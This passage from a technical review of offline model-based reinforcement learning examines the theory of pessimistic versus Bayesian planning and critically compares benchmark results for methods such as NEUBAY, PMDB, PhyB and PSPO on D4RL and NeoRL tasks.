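where $n$ is the number of recorded transitions and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The coefficient $C(\pi)$ can't exceed $C_\infty(\pi)$, and it is often much smaller. It compares a model's average squared error (in total variation distance) on the states $\pi$ visits with its error on the data, and takes the largest ratio over the models in the class. A state that never occurs in the data does no harm if every model that is right on the data is also right there.

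The comparison policy doesn't have to be the best one, and it may use memory. If the data covers the best policy poorly, the agent is still guaranteed to do nearly as well as a good policy with better coverage. But the guarantee is weak if the data covers no good policy, as can happen in the slot machine of Ni and colleagues.

#### Posterior sampling without a penalty

The minimum over models is hard to compute, so Uehara and Sun also analyse an algorithm that avoids it. In each round, the algorithm draws a new model from the posterior and shifts the policy slightly towards actions that do better than average in that model. It uses no penalty or worst case, but the policy can't keep exploiting the same error because the drawn models differ where data are scarce.

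A lower bound still appears in the proof, though the agent never computes it. Take the simpler case in which the agent draws one model $T'$ and follows its best policy. Write $\pi_T$ for the best policy under $T$. The true and drawn models have the same posterior distribution, so $L(\pi_T)$ and $L(\pi_{T'})$ have the same average. Replacing one with the other gives

$$\mathbb E\big[J(\pi_T,T)-J(\pi_{T'},T)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb E\big[J(\pi_T,T)-L(\pi_T)\big]$$

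apart from a small term for the chance that $L$ fails. The right-hand side is the pessimist's guarantee, averaged over the prior. The same limit therefore applies to the Bayes-optimal policy, whose average gap can't be larger than the sampler's.

With a correct prior, an agent can therefore benefit from partial coverage without explicit pessimism, but it loses the guarantee for each individual environment. The average coverage coefficient must also be finite, and a single environment with positive weight can make it infinite. If no recorded journey used the new road, the best policy has no coverage when $p=0.6$ or $p=0.9$, and the theorem sets no limit. Maximising the average is still the best the agent can do on average, but the theorem doesn't establish how good that is.

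The full algorithm's guarantee includes a term that shrinks with the number of rounds. With $\gamma=0.99$ and three actions, that term takes about 18 million rounds to fall below 10. The theorem also bounds the gap of the best policy produced across all rounds, but the algorithm returns the last one, and an offline agent can't test the policies to find out which is best.

### Pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules

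The argument for pessimism shows that a lower bound is enough for a guarantee. It doesn't show that other rules do worse. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared the alternatives on a slot machine with $k$ arms, where the data contain $n_i$ pulls of arm $i$. The agent picks one arm, the one with the highest

$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

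where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average payout in the data. A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it neutral, and a positive $\alpha$ makes it optimistic.

They proved that all three rules are minimax optimal, apart from logarithmic factors. That is, no other rule has a much smaller gap in its own worst environment. For any $\alpha$ within the usual confidence limits, the largest gap over all environments is of order

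$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{\min_i n_i}}$$

and no rule can improve on $1/\sqrt{\min_i n_i}$ by more than a constant factor.

Without exploration, an optimist does as well as a pessimist because the arm with the fewest pulls determines the worst case. An arm pulled only once could be the best or the worst, and a rule that is right in one case is wrong in the other. All rules are then equally good in the minimax sense because none can guarantee anything. At the fork, the new road and the canal road likewise have the same largest gap of 35.

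The rules differ a great deal in particular environments. A pessimist does well if at least one good arm has many recorded pulls. An optimist does well if, for some good arm, every worse arm has many recorded pulls, because it can then rule those arms out. The first condition is easier to meet. Xiao and colleagues show that when five of ten arms, chosen at random, are well recorded, the pessimistic rule has a better guarantee than the optimistic rule in at least 99.6% of cases. With two arms, the figure is 50%. In their simulations, the actual gaps followed the same pattern.

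Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can be close to the best in every environment. For any rule, there is an environment where its gap is many times that of some other minimax-optimal rule, and the ratio has no upper limit as the data grow. The proof compares the rule with one that is biased towards the arm that happens to be better. The difference matters less than the ratio suggests, since in the environments they construct one arm is much better than the other and both rules almost never choose wrongly. The ratio is huge because the other rule's gap is even closer to zero.

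Dividing the gap in each environment by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value from the data separates the rules. By this measure, the pessimistic rule is close to optimal and the other two can be arbitrarily worse. Jin, Yang and Wang's optimality result uses a similar weighting, based on the variance under the best policy.

The weighting favours pessimism partly by construction. It penalises poor performance more when the best arm is well recorded, which is when a pessimist succeeds, than when the best arm has few records, which is when a pessimist fails. This is sensible if a competent policy collected the data. It makes less sense if the policy mostly chose bad arms, because the best arm is then probably among those with few records. An agent that knows which kind of policy collected the data should include that information in its prior.

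### When averaging beats the worst case

Ni and colleagues developed NEUBAY's theory to show that averaging can do better than worst-case planning when the data are poor. They begin with two kinds of coverage. For a candidate $T'$, let $e_{T'}(\pi)$ be its average squared error on the states and actions that $\pi$ visits under $T'$, and let $e_{T'}(\mathcal D)$ be its average squared error on the data. The robust and Bayesian coefficients are

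$$C_{\text{rob}}(\pi)=\max_{T'}\frac{e_{T'}(\pi)}{e_{T'}(\mathcal D)},\qquad C_{\text{Bayes}}(\pi)=\frac{\mathbb E_{T'\sim b}\,[e_{T'}(\pi)]}{\mathbb E_{T'\sim b}\,[e_{T'}(\mathcal D)]}$$

The Bayesian coefficient averages the numerator and the denominator before dividing. The result is a weighted average of the individual ratios, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

The Bayesian coefficient can be finite even if the robust coefficient is infinite. Ni and colleagues consider two candidates, one slightly wrong everywhere and the other exactly right on the data but wrong somewhere the policy goes. Suppose the first has a squared error of 0.01 everywhere, and the second has an error of 0 on the data and 0.25 along the policy's path. The second candidate's ratio is $0.25/0$, which makes the robust coefficient infinite. With equal weights, the Bayesian coefficient is $(0.005+0.125)/(0.005+0)=26$.

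The coefficient in this example is finite only because the first candidate has some error on the data, so the example is less reassuring than it looks. If that candidate's squared error fell to 0.0001 everywhere, the coefficient would rise to about 2,500, even though the average error along the policy's path would fall slightly. If both candidates were exactly right on the data, the coefficient would be infinite too.

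#### The upper bound

Ni and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap of the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_B$ is at most

$$\frac{8r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\lvert\mathcal M\rvert/\delta)}{n}}\;\sqrt{\max\big\{C_{\text{Bayes}}(\pi_T),\;C_{\text{Bayes}}(\pi_B)\big\}}$$

where rewards lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, $\mathcal M$ is a finite set of models that includes every candidate, and $\pi_T$ is the best policy in the true environment. The second coefficient is the price of giving up pessimism. The agent might overestimate the policy it chooses, so that policy needs coverage as well as the best one. Even so, this is a weaker requirement than covering every policy.

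Now suppose $\gamma=0.99$, $r_{\max}=1$, and the agent has a million transitions, 100 models, a failure probability of 0.05 and coverage coefficients of 1. The limit is

$$80{,}000\times\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2000}{1{,}000{,}000}}\approx221$$

Returns lie between $-100$ and 100, so no policy can have a gap above 200, and the bound holds for every policy, including the worst possible one. Two million transitions, the size of the largest standard locomotion dataset, would lower the bound to 156, and lowering it to 10 would take about 490 million. With a coverage coefficient of 26, as in the two-candidate example, the same bounds would require 26 times as many transitions. The bound is loose mostly because the horizon is long. With $\gamma=0.9$ and the original million transitions, it is 2.2, when the largest possible gap is 20.

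The proof also assumes that every candidate with positive weight fits the data as well as the best-fitting model. The true model must be among them, but with noisy data some other model usually fits slightly better. The assumption conflicts with the two-candidate example too. Given enough data, the first candidate would fit worse than the second and drop out, which would make the coefficient infinite.

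#### The existence theorem

The main theorem compares the Bayes-optimal policy with the worst-case policy $\pi_W$, which has the highest minimum return over $\mathcal M$. It asserts that there are problems in which

$$J(\pi_B,T)-J(\pi_W,T)>\frac{8r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\lvert\mathcal M\rvert/\delta_0)}{n}}\Big(\sqrt{C_{\text{rob}}(\pi_W)}-\sqrt{\max\{C_{\text{Bayes}}(\pi_T),C_{\text{Bayes}}(\pi_B)\}}\Big)$$

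If the robust coefficient is the larger one, the right-hand side is positive and averaging wins. This is an existence result. It shows that such problems can be constructed, and it gives no reason to expect that a particular dataset is one of them. It rests on these assumptions:

- The discount factor is above 1/2.
- The true model has positive weight in the belief, and the uncertainty set contains every model that does.
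- The author of the proof chooses the dataset, the uncertainty set and the belief.
- The inequality holds with probability at least $\delta_0$, which is 1/8 in the proof.
- The candidates with positive weight all fit the data equally well, as in the upper bound.

The construction uses a slot machine with two arms. The first arm pays 1 with probability $1/2$. The second arm, which is rarely pulled in the data, pays 1 with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$ in the true environment and $1/2-\varepsilon$ in the only alternative. Ni and colleagues calculate how hard it is to tell the two environments apart as if the data listed only the payouts, not which arm produced each one. An ordinary offline dataset includes the actions, which makes the environments easier to tell apart.

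The robust coefficient has a more basic problem. The worst-case policy always pulls the first arm, on which the two models agree, so its coefficient is 0 by the definition above. The proof assumes that the coefficient can be chosen freely, as long as it is at least 1. If the coefficient is 0, the right-hand side can't be positive, and the inequality no longer shows that averaging does better.

The example supports the conclusion without using the inequality. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, always pulling the first arm is worth 50, and always pulling the second is worth 60 or 40, depending on which model is true. A worst-case planner that considers both models possible pulls the first arm forever. An agent that averages over a belief favouring the better model pulls the second, and earns 10 more than the planner if that model is true. If the other model is true, the worst-case planner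 has made the best choice, and the averaging agent loses up to 10, depending on how soon it switches to the first arm.

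## What the benchmark experiments show

Ni and colleagues designed the slot machine in their proof so that averaging over the belief would beat worst-case planning. Researchers mostly use two collections of offline datasets, D4RL and NeoRL, to compare methods on problems that weren't designed to favour any of them. Each dataset comes with a simulator of the true environment, so researchers can measure how well the finished policy performs.

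### The datasets and the scores

The most widely used part of D4RL has three simulated robots. HalfCheetah runs, Hopper hops on one leg and Walker2d walks on two. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends early if Hopper or Walker2d falls. Each robot has four standard datasets. The test with a perfect model used three: medium (a million transitions), medium-replay (100,000 to 200,000, called "mixed" in that test) and medium-expert (two million). The fourth, random, has a million transitions from a policy that acts at random.

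Some papers add "expert" and "full-replay" datasets, which makes 18 in total instead of 12.

NeoRL uses nearly the same robots as D4RL, and its datasets come from policies of low, medium or high skill. These policies act less randomly than D4RL's, so the data are less varied. Some datasets for D4RL's robotic hand, Adroit, contain as few as 5,000 transitions from human demonstrations. In the AntMaze tasks, the robot receives a reward only when it reaches the goal. A route planner guided the robot that collected the data, so the recorded paths keep to narrow corridors.

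Scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100, but the experts aren't optimal, so an agent can score up to about 120. To score well, an agent often has to do better than anything in its data. Guo and colleagues report that the best episode in HalfCheetah's medium dataset scores 45.0, while their method, PMDB, scores 75.6.

### Long rollouts in place of a penalty

NEUBAY is the clearest test of averaging because it doesn't penalise uncertainty. Ni and colleagues train 128 networks on each dataset and keep the 100 with the lowest error on held-out transitions. Each imagined rollout starts from a recorded history and uses one network throughout.

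The rollout stops at the end of the episode, or earlier if the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. After an early stop, the agent adds its estimate of the value of the remaining steps, so unlike MOReL, it doesn't penalize the policy for reaching unfamiliar states. In 21 of the 23 tasks with long episodes, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Earlier methods typically stopped after a few steps.

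A rollout of $H$ steps gives the agent this estimate of the value of its first action:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{j}\,\hat r_{t+j+1}}_{\text{imagined rewards}}\;+\;\gamma^{H}\underbrace{Q(\hat h_{t+H},\hat a_{t+H})}_{\text{estimated remaining value}}$$

where $\hat h$ is the history so far, including the imagined steps. The Q-value at the end is the part most prone to overestimation, as the edge-of-reach states showed, and a longer rollout discounts its error more.

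Suppose the agent overestimates the final Q-value by 100 and each imagined reward by 0.1, with $\gamma=0.99$. After a 5-step rollout, the total error is about 96, almost all of it from the Q-value. After 64 steps it is 57, and after 512 steps it is about 11, almost all of it from the rewards. If the model overestimated each reward by 1 instead, the error would be about 100 at any length. Long rollouts therefore help only if the model's rewards are more reliable than the agent's value estimates.

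To keep the model usable for that long, Ni and colleagues add layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each network to a fixed size. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so the distance it moves in $H$ steps grows at most in proportion to $H$. They replayed recorded actions in 18 combinations of training and test data. The largest errors exploded in 16 of them without layer normalisation and in none with it. The limit prevents absurd predictions, but predictions within it can still be wrong.

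The cut-off also has a weakness when a policy heads straight for unfamiliar states, because its rollouts stop after a few steps and the agent again depends on an unreliable Q-value. NEUBAY is also still somewhat cautious, since it trains ten value functions and uses the lower of two randomly chosen ones for its training targets. Ni and colleagues regard this as a standard way to stabilise training, but acknowledge that it may cause mild underestimation.

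### Where averaging wins and loses

The table compares NEUBAY's average scores with those of the best rival that also learns a model. All three rivals are conservative methods.

| | NEUBAY | Best model-based rival |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots (12 datasets) | 80.1 | **83.6** (VIPO) |
| NeoRL robots (9) | 64.7 | **73.3** (VIPO) |
| Adroit (6) | 21.1 | **28.1** (MoMo) |
| AntMaze (6) | 28.8 | **64.9** (LEQ) |

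Ni and colleagues call NEUBAY competitive with leading conservative methods, which is fair for the D4RL robot tasks, but on AntMaze it scores less than half as much as LEQ. On Adroit, ReBRAC, a conservative method with no model of the dynamics, outscores NEUBAY, averaging 35.2.

NEUBAY scores highest of the compared methods on 7 of the 33 datasets, though it leads by less than 2 points on four of these. One of its clearest successes is on Walker2d's medium data, where it scores 106.4 and the next-best method scores 95.5.

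Ni and colleagues sort the datasets by quality and coverage to see when averaging works. They count NEUBAY among the best methods if its score isn't significantly below the highest.

| | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

This pattern partly fits the slot-machine experiment, where an agent that averaged did best when the data omitted the better arm. But NEUBAY still scores zero on three of the 11 low-quality datasets. The counting rule also favors methods whose results vary widely across training runs. On Hopper's random data, NEUBAY averages 24.5 and the best method 33.4, but the difference isn't significant because NEUBAY's standard deviation across runs is 28.5.

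NEUBAY has more trouble with narrow datasets, possibly because its ensemble represents uncertainty poorly on them. In the large mazes, it often stays near the start or runs into walls. It gets no useful signal until it reaches the goal, and collisions are hard to model.

### Penalties, cut-offs and memory

Ni and colleagues also changed one part of NEUBAY at a time. In these tests, the penalty is the weight shown multiplied by the ratio of the networks' disagreement to its average on the dataset. A 90% cut-off stops a rollout when disagreement exceeds its 90th percentile over the recorded state-action pairs. The Adroit and AntMaze averages leave out tasks where NEUBAY scores about zero.

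| | D4RL robots | NeoRL robots | Adroit (3) | AntMaze (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard NEUBAY | 80.1 | 64.7 | **42.2** | **43.2** |
| Penalty weight 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| Penalty weight 0.2 | **80.4** | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| Penalty weight 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| Penalty weight 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |
| Cut-off at 99.9% | 69.6 | 58.8 | 17.8 | 35.8 |
| Cut-off at 99% | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
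| Cut-off at 90% | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |
| No memory | 75.8 | **66.8** | 36.4 | 1.3 |

On the D4RL robots, a small penalty changes the average score little and a large one lowers it. Scores on some datasets still rise a lot. A weight of 0.2 raises the score on Hopper's medium data from 54.2 to 105.8, and a weight of 0.04 raises it on Hopper's random data from 24.5 to 48.2. Choosing the best weight for each of the 12 datasets, including zero, would give an average of 86.8, which is above VIPO's 83.6. This figure is biased upward, because picking the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky runs. Even so, it suggests that a penalty of the right size can help, though an offline agent usually doesn't know what that size is.

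The cut-off has a much larger effect. At 90%, rollouts last roughly 1 to 10 steps, and the agent scores 5 or less on 16 of the 28 datasets. In these cases, its value estimates are far above its real returns. Scores also fall with shorter rollouts when the length is fixed. On the D4RL robots, the average score is 70.6 with 256 steps, 24.8 with 10 and 14.8 with 3.

All the robot datasets that collapse at the 90% cut-off belong to Hopper or Walker2d. HalfCheetah never scores below 25 at this setting. This may be because a HalfCheetah episode doesn't end when the robot stumbles, so the robot can recover from a bad action that the agent overrated.

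These tests show that NEUBAY needs long rollouts when it has no penalty. They don't show that other methods need them, because the tests never combined short rollouts with a penalty. MOBILE, which uses both, averages 80.0 on the same 12 datasets, practically the same as NEUBAY. Long rollouts can also be combined with a penalty, as in ADM-v2, a 2026 method that uses full-length rollouts.

Memory matters less on the robot tasks than the theory of adaptive policies would suggest. The memoryless version scores slightly higher on NeoRL. It scores lower overall on D4RL only because of Hopper's medium-replay dataset, where removing memory cuts the score from 110.6 to 47.2. On the other 11 D4RL datasets, it averages 78.4, compared with 77.4 with memory.

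Ni and colleagues suggest that the robot tasks involve little uncertainty, so a single observation may often be enough to identify the model. In AntMaze, by contrast, the agent has to learn the layout of the maze, and the score falls almost to zero without memory. The robot scores therefore mostly reflect averaging combined with long rollouts, and they provide little evidence about whether adapting during an episode helps.

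### Scores for reweighted beliefs

When PMDB appeared in 2022, the leading method was EDAC, a model-free method that lowers its value estimates where an ensemble of value functions disagrees. PMDB averaged 88.2 over 18 datasets, compared with 85.2 for EDAC. Guo and colleagues ran PMDB with the same settings on every dataset, whereas EDAC's settings were tuned for each one, so the comparison, if anything, understates PMDB's advantage.

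Lin and colleagues later reported an average of 91.0 for PhyB, which mixes several of the worst candidates and was also run with fixed settings. In their tests, PSPO, which favours candidates that agree with the critic, reached 91.2. NEUBAY and VIPO have results for only 12 of these datasets, so the last column gives every method's average on those 12.

| | Treatment of uncertainty | 18 datasets | Shared 12 |
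|---|---|---|---|
| EDAC | lowers uncertain values, no model | 85.2 | 76.0 |
| PMDB | usually selects a bad candidate | 88.2 | 79.9 |
| PhyB | mixes the worst candidates | 91.0 | 81.7 |
| PSPO | favours candidates that fit the critic | **91.2** | **84.0** |
| NEUBAY | averages over candidates | – | 80.1 |
| VIPO | penalises uncertainty | – | 83.6 |

Leaving out the expert and full-replay datasets lowers the averages by 7 to 9 points, so averages over different sets of datasets aren't comparable. On the shared datasets, the five model-based methods score within about 4 points of one another, although they treat uncertainty in very different ways. Differences this small could easily come from network design or tuning.

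In PhyB's ablation, replacing the mix with a single model from the lowest $k$ reduces the average score over 12 datasets from 103.1 to 92.0. Much of this 11-point drop may reflect how the simplified version picks its model rather than the loss of mixing, because PMDB also uses a single model at each step and averages 100.0 on the same datasets.

PSPO keeps the policy close to the one that collected the data, although it is described as free of pessimism. Removing this restriction lowered the score on all 18 datasets, by 4.7% to 78.6%. PSPO's results therefore don't show that an agent can do without caution altogether.

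Chen and colleagues report that BA-MCTS, the tree-search method, significantly outperformed leading offline methods on 12 D4RL tasks. Because BA-MCTS also relies on short rollouts and a penalty, these results support combining a belief with search and caution, but they can't show how much the belief contributes.

### How far to trust the comparisons

NEUBAY has two settings that Ni and colleagues tuned for each dataset. For the D4RL robot datasets, they tried 15 combinations, tested the resulting policies in the true environment and reported the best. This is common practice, including for the competing methods, but a real offline agent can't test its policies before choosing one.

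Choosing the best-scoring of 15 combinations of settings can also inflate the reported score. On Walker2d's medium data, NEUBAY's standard deviation across six training runs is 23, so the average of six runs has a standard error of about 9. If all 15 combinations were equally good and equally noisy, the best would look about 16 points better than it really is. The actual inflation is probably smaller, because some combinations are better than others. Ni and colleagues propose choosing settings by testing policies in the learned models instead.

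PMDB, PhyB and PSPO avoid most of this tuning, but their scores come from only four training runs each. The number of datasets also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Lin and colleagues compared PSPO with PMDB in a paired test over 18 datasets and found a significant difference, with a one-sided $p$-value of about 0.029. A two-sided test gives about 0.06.

Both tests treat the datasets as independent, although they come from only three robots. PSPO's average gain over PMDB is 0.7 points on HalfCheetah, 2.3 on Hopper and 6.3 on Walker2d. Counting each robot once gives a one-sided $p$-value of about 0.10.

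The fork shows why the number of environments matters. An agent that averages earns 35 more than a worst-case planner if $p=0.9$ and 35 less if $p=0.2$. Recording a hundred datasets at that fork wouldn't show which agent does better across environments, because $p$ would be the same in all of them.

The papers also differ in which methods they compare against. Ni and colleagues leave out PMDB. The PhyB and PSPO tables omit VIPO and NEUBAY, and the PSPO table also omits PhyB. Some papers rerun older methods and occasionally get surprising results. In the PhyB and PSPO papers, ADM, the predecessor of ADM-v2, scores 5.5 on Walker2d's expert data, where imitating the recorded actions scores 108.7. This failure lowers ADM's average over 18 datasets by almost 6 points.

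### Random outcomes and rare failures

The robot simulators are nearly deterministic. Apart from a slightly random starting position, the same actions lead to the same result, so almost all the agent's uncertainty about the next state is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of data. A method that doesn't distinguish this uncertainty from randomness in the environment loses little performance here, but it might do badly in a market or a hospital, where outcomes are more random.

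Some recent papers also test on stochastic environments. Chen and colleagues report that BA-MCTS outperformed leading methods on three stochastic control tasks for a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. Lin and colleagues tested PhyB on a currency-exchange task with a deadline, which Rigter and colleagues had used to test 1R2R. The table shows some of the scores, with standard deviations.

| | Score |
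|---|---|
| PhyB | **101.6** ± 3.7 |
| TD3+BC | 100.4 ± 3.6 |
| RAMBO | 99.6 ± 0.6 |
| PMDB | 85.5 ± 2.3 |
| 1R2R | 78.8 ± 1.6 |
| MOPO | 64.7 ± 21.8 |

Only some of PhyB's strong rivals fail on this task, although Lin and colleagues conclude that they largely do. TD3+BC, which has no model of the dynamics, and RAMBO score almost the same as PhyB. So does 1R2R when its risk aversion is removed, with an average of 99.7 in the earlier tests by Rigter and colleagues. PMDB's lower score might mean that its fixed degree of pessimism is too strong here, but one task isn't enough to tell.

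Environments can also change after the data were recorded, as in RefPlan's tests with a steep slope and a disabled joint. Standard scores don't measure how well a policy adapts to such changes.

Average scores don't show how often a policy fails badly. A policy that always scores 90 has the same average as one that scores 100 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. The standard deviations in these papers mostly measure differences between training runs, but those differences can also matter more than the averages. On three of the 12 D4RL robot datasets, NEUBAY's standard deviation is above 19, while VIPO's is never above 2. Someone who can train only one policy and can't test it first might reasonably prefer VIPO even where NEUBAY's average is higher.

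In the currency task, 1R2R's average return is well below RAMBO's, but 1R2R is designed to improve its worst runs even if that lowers its average.
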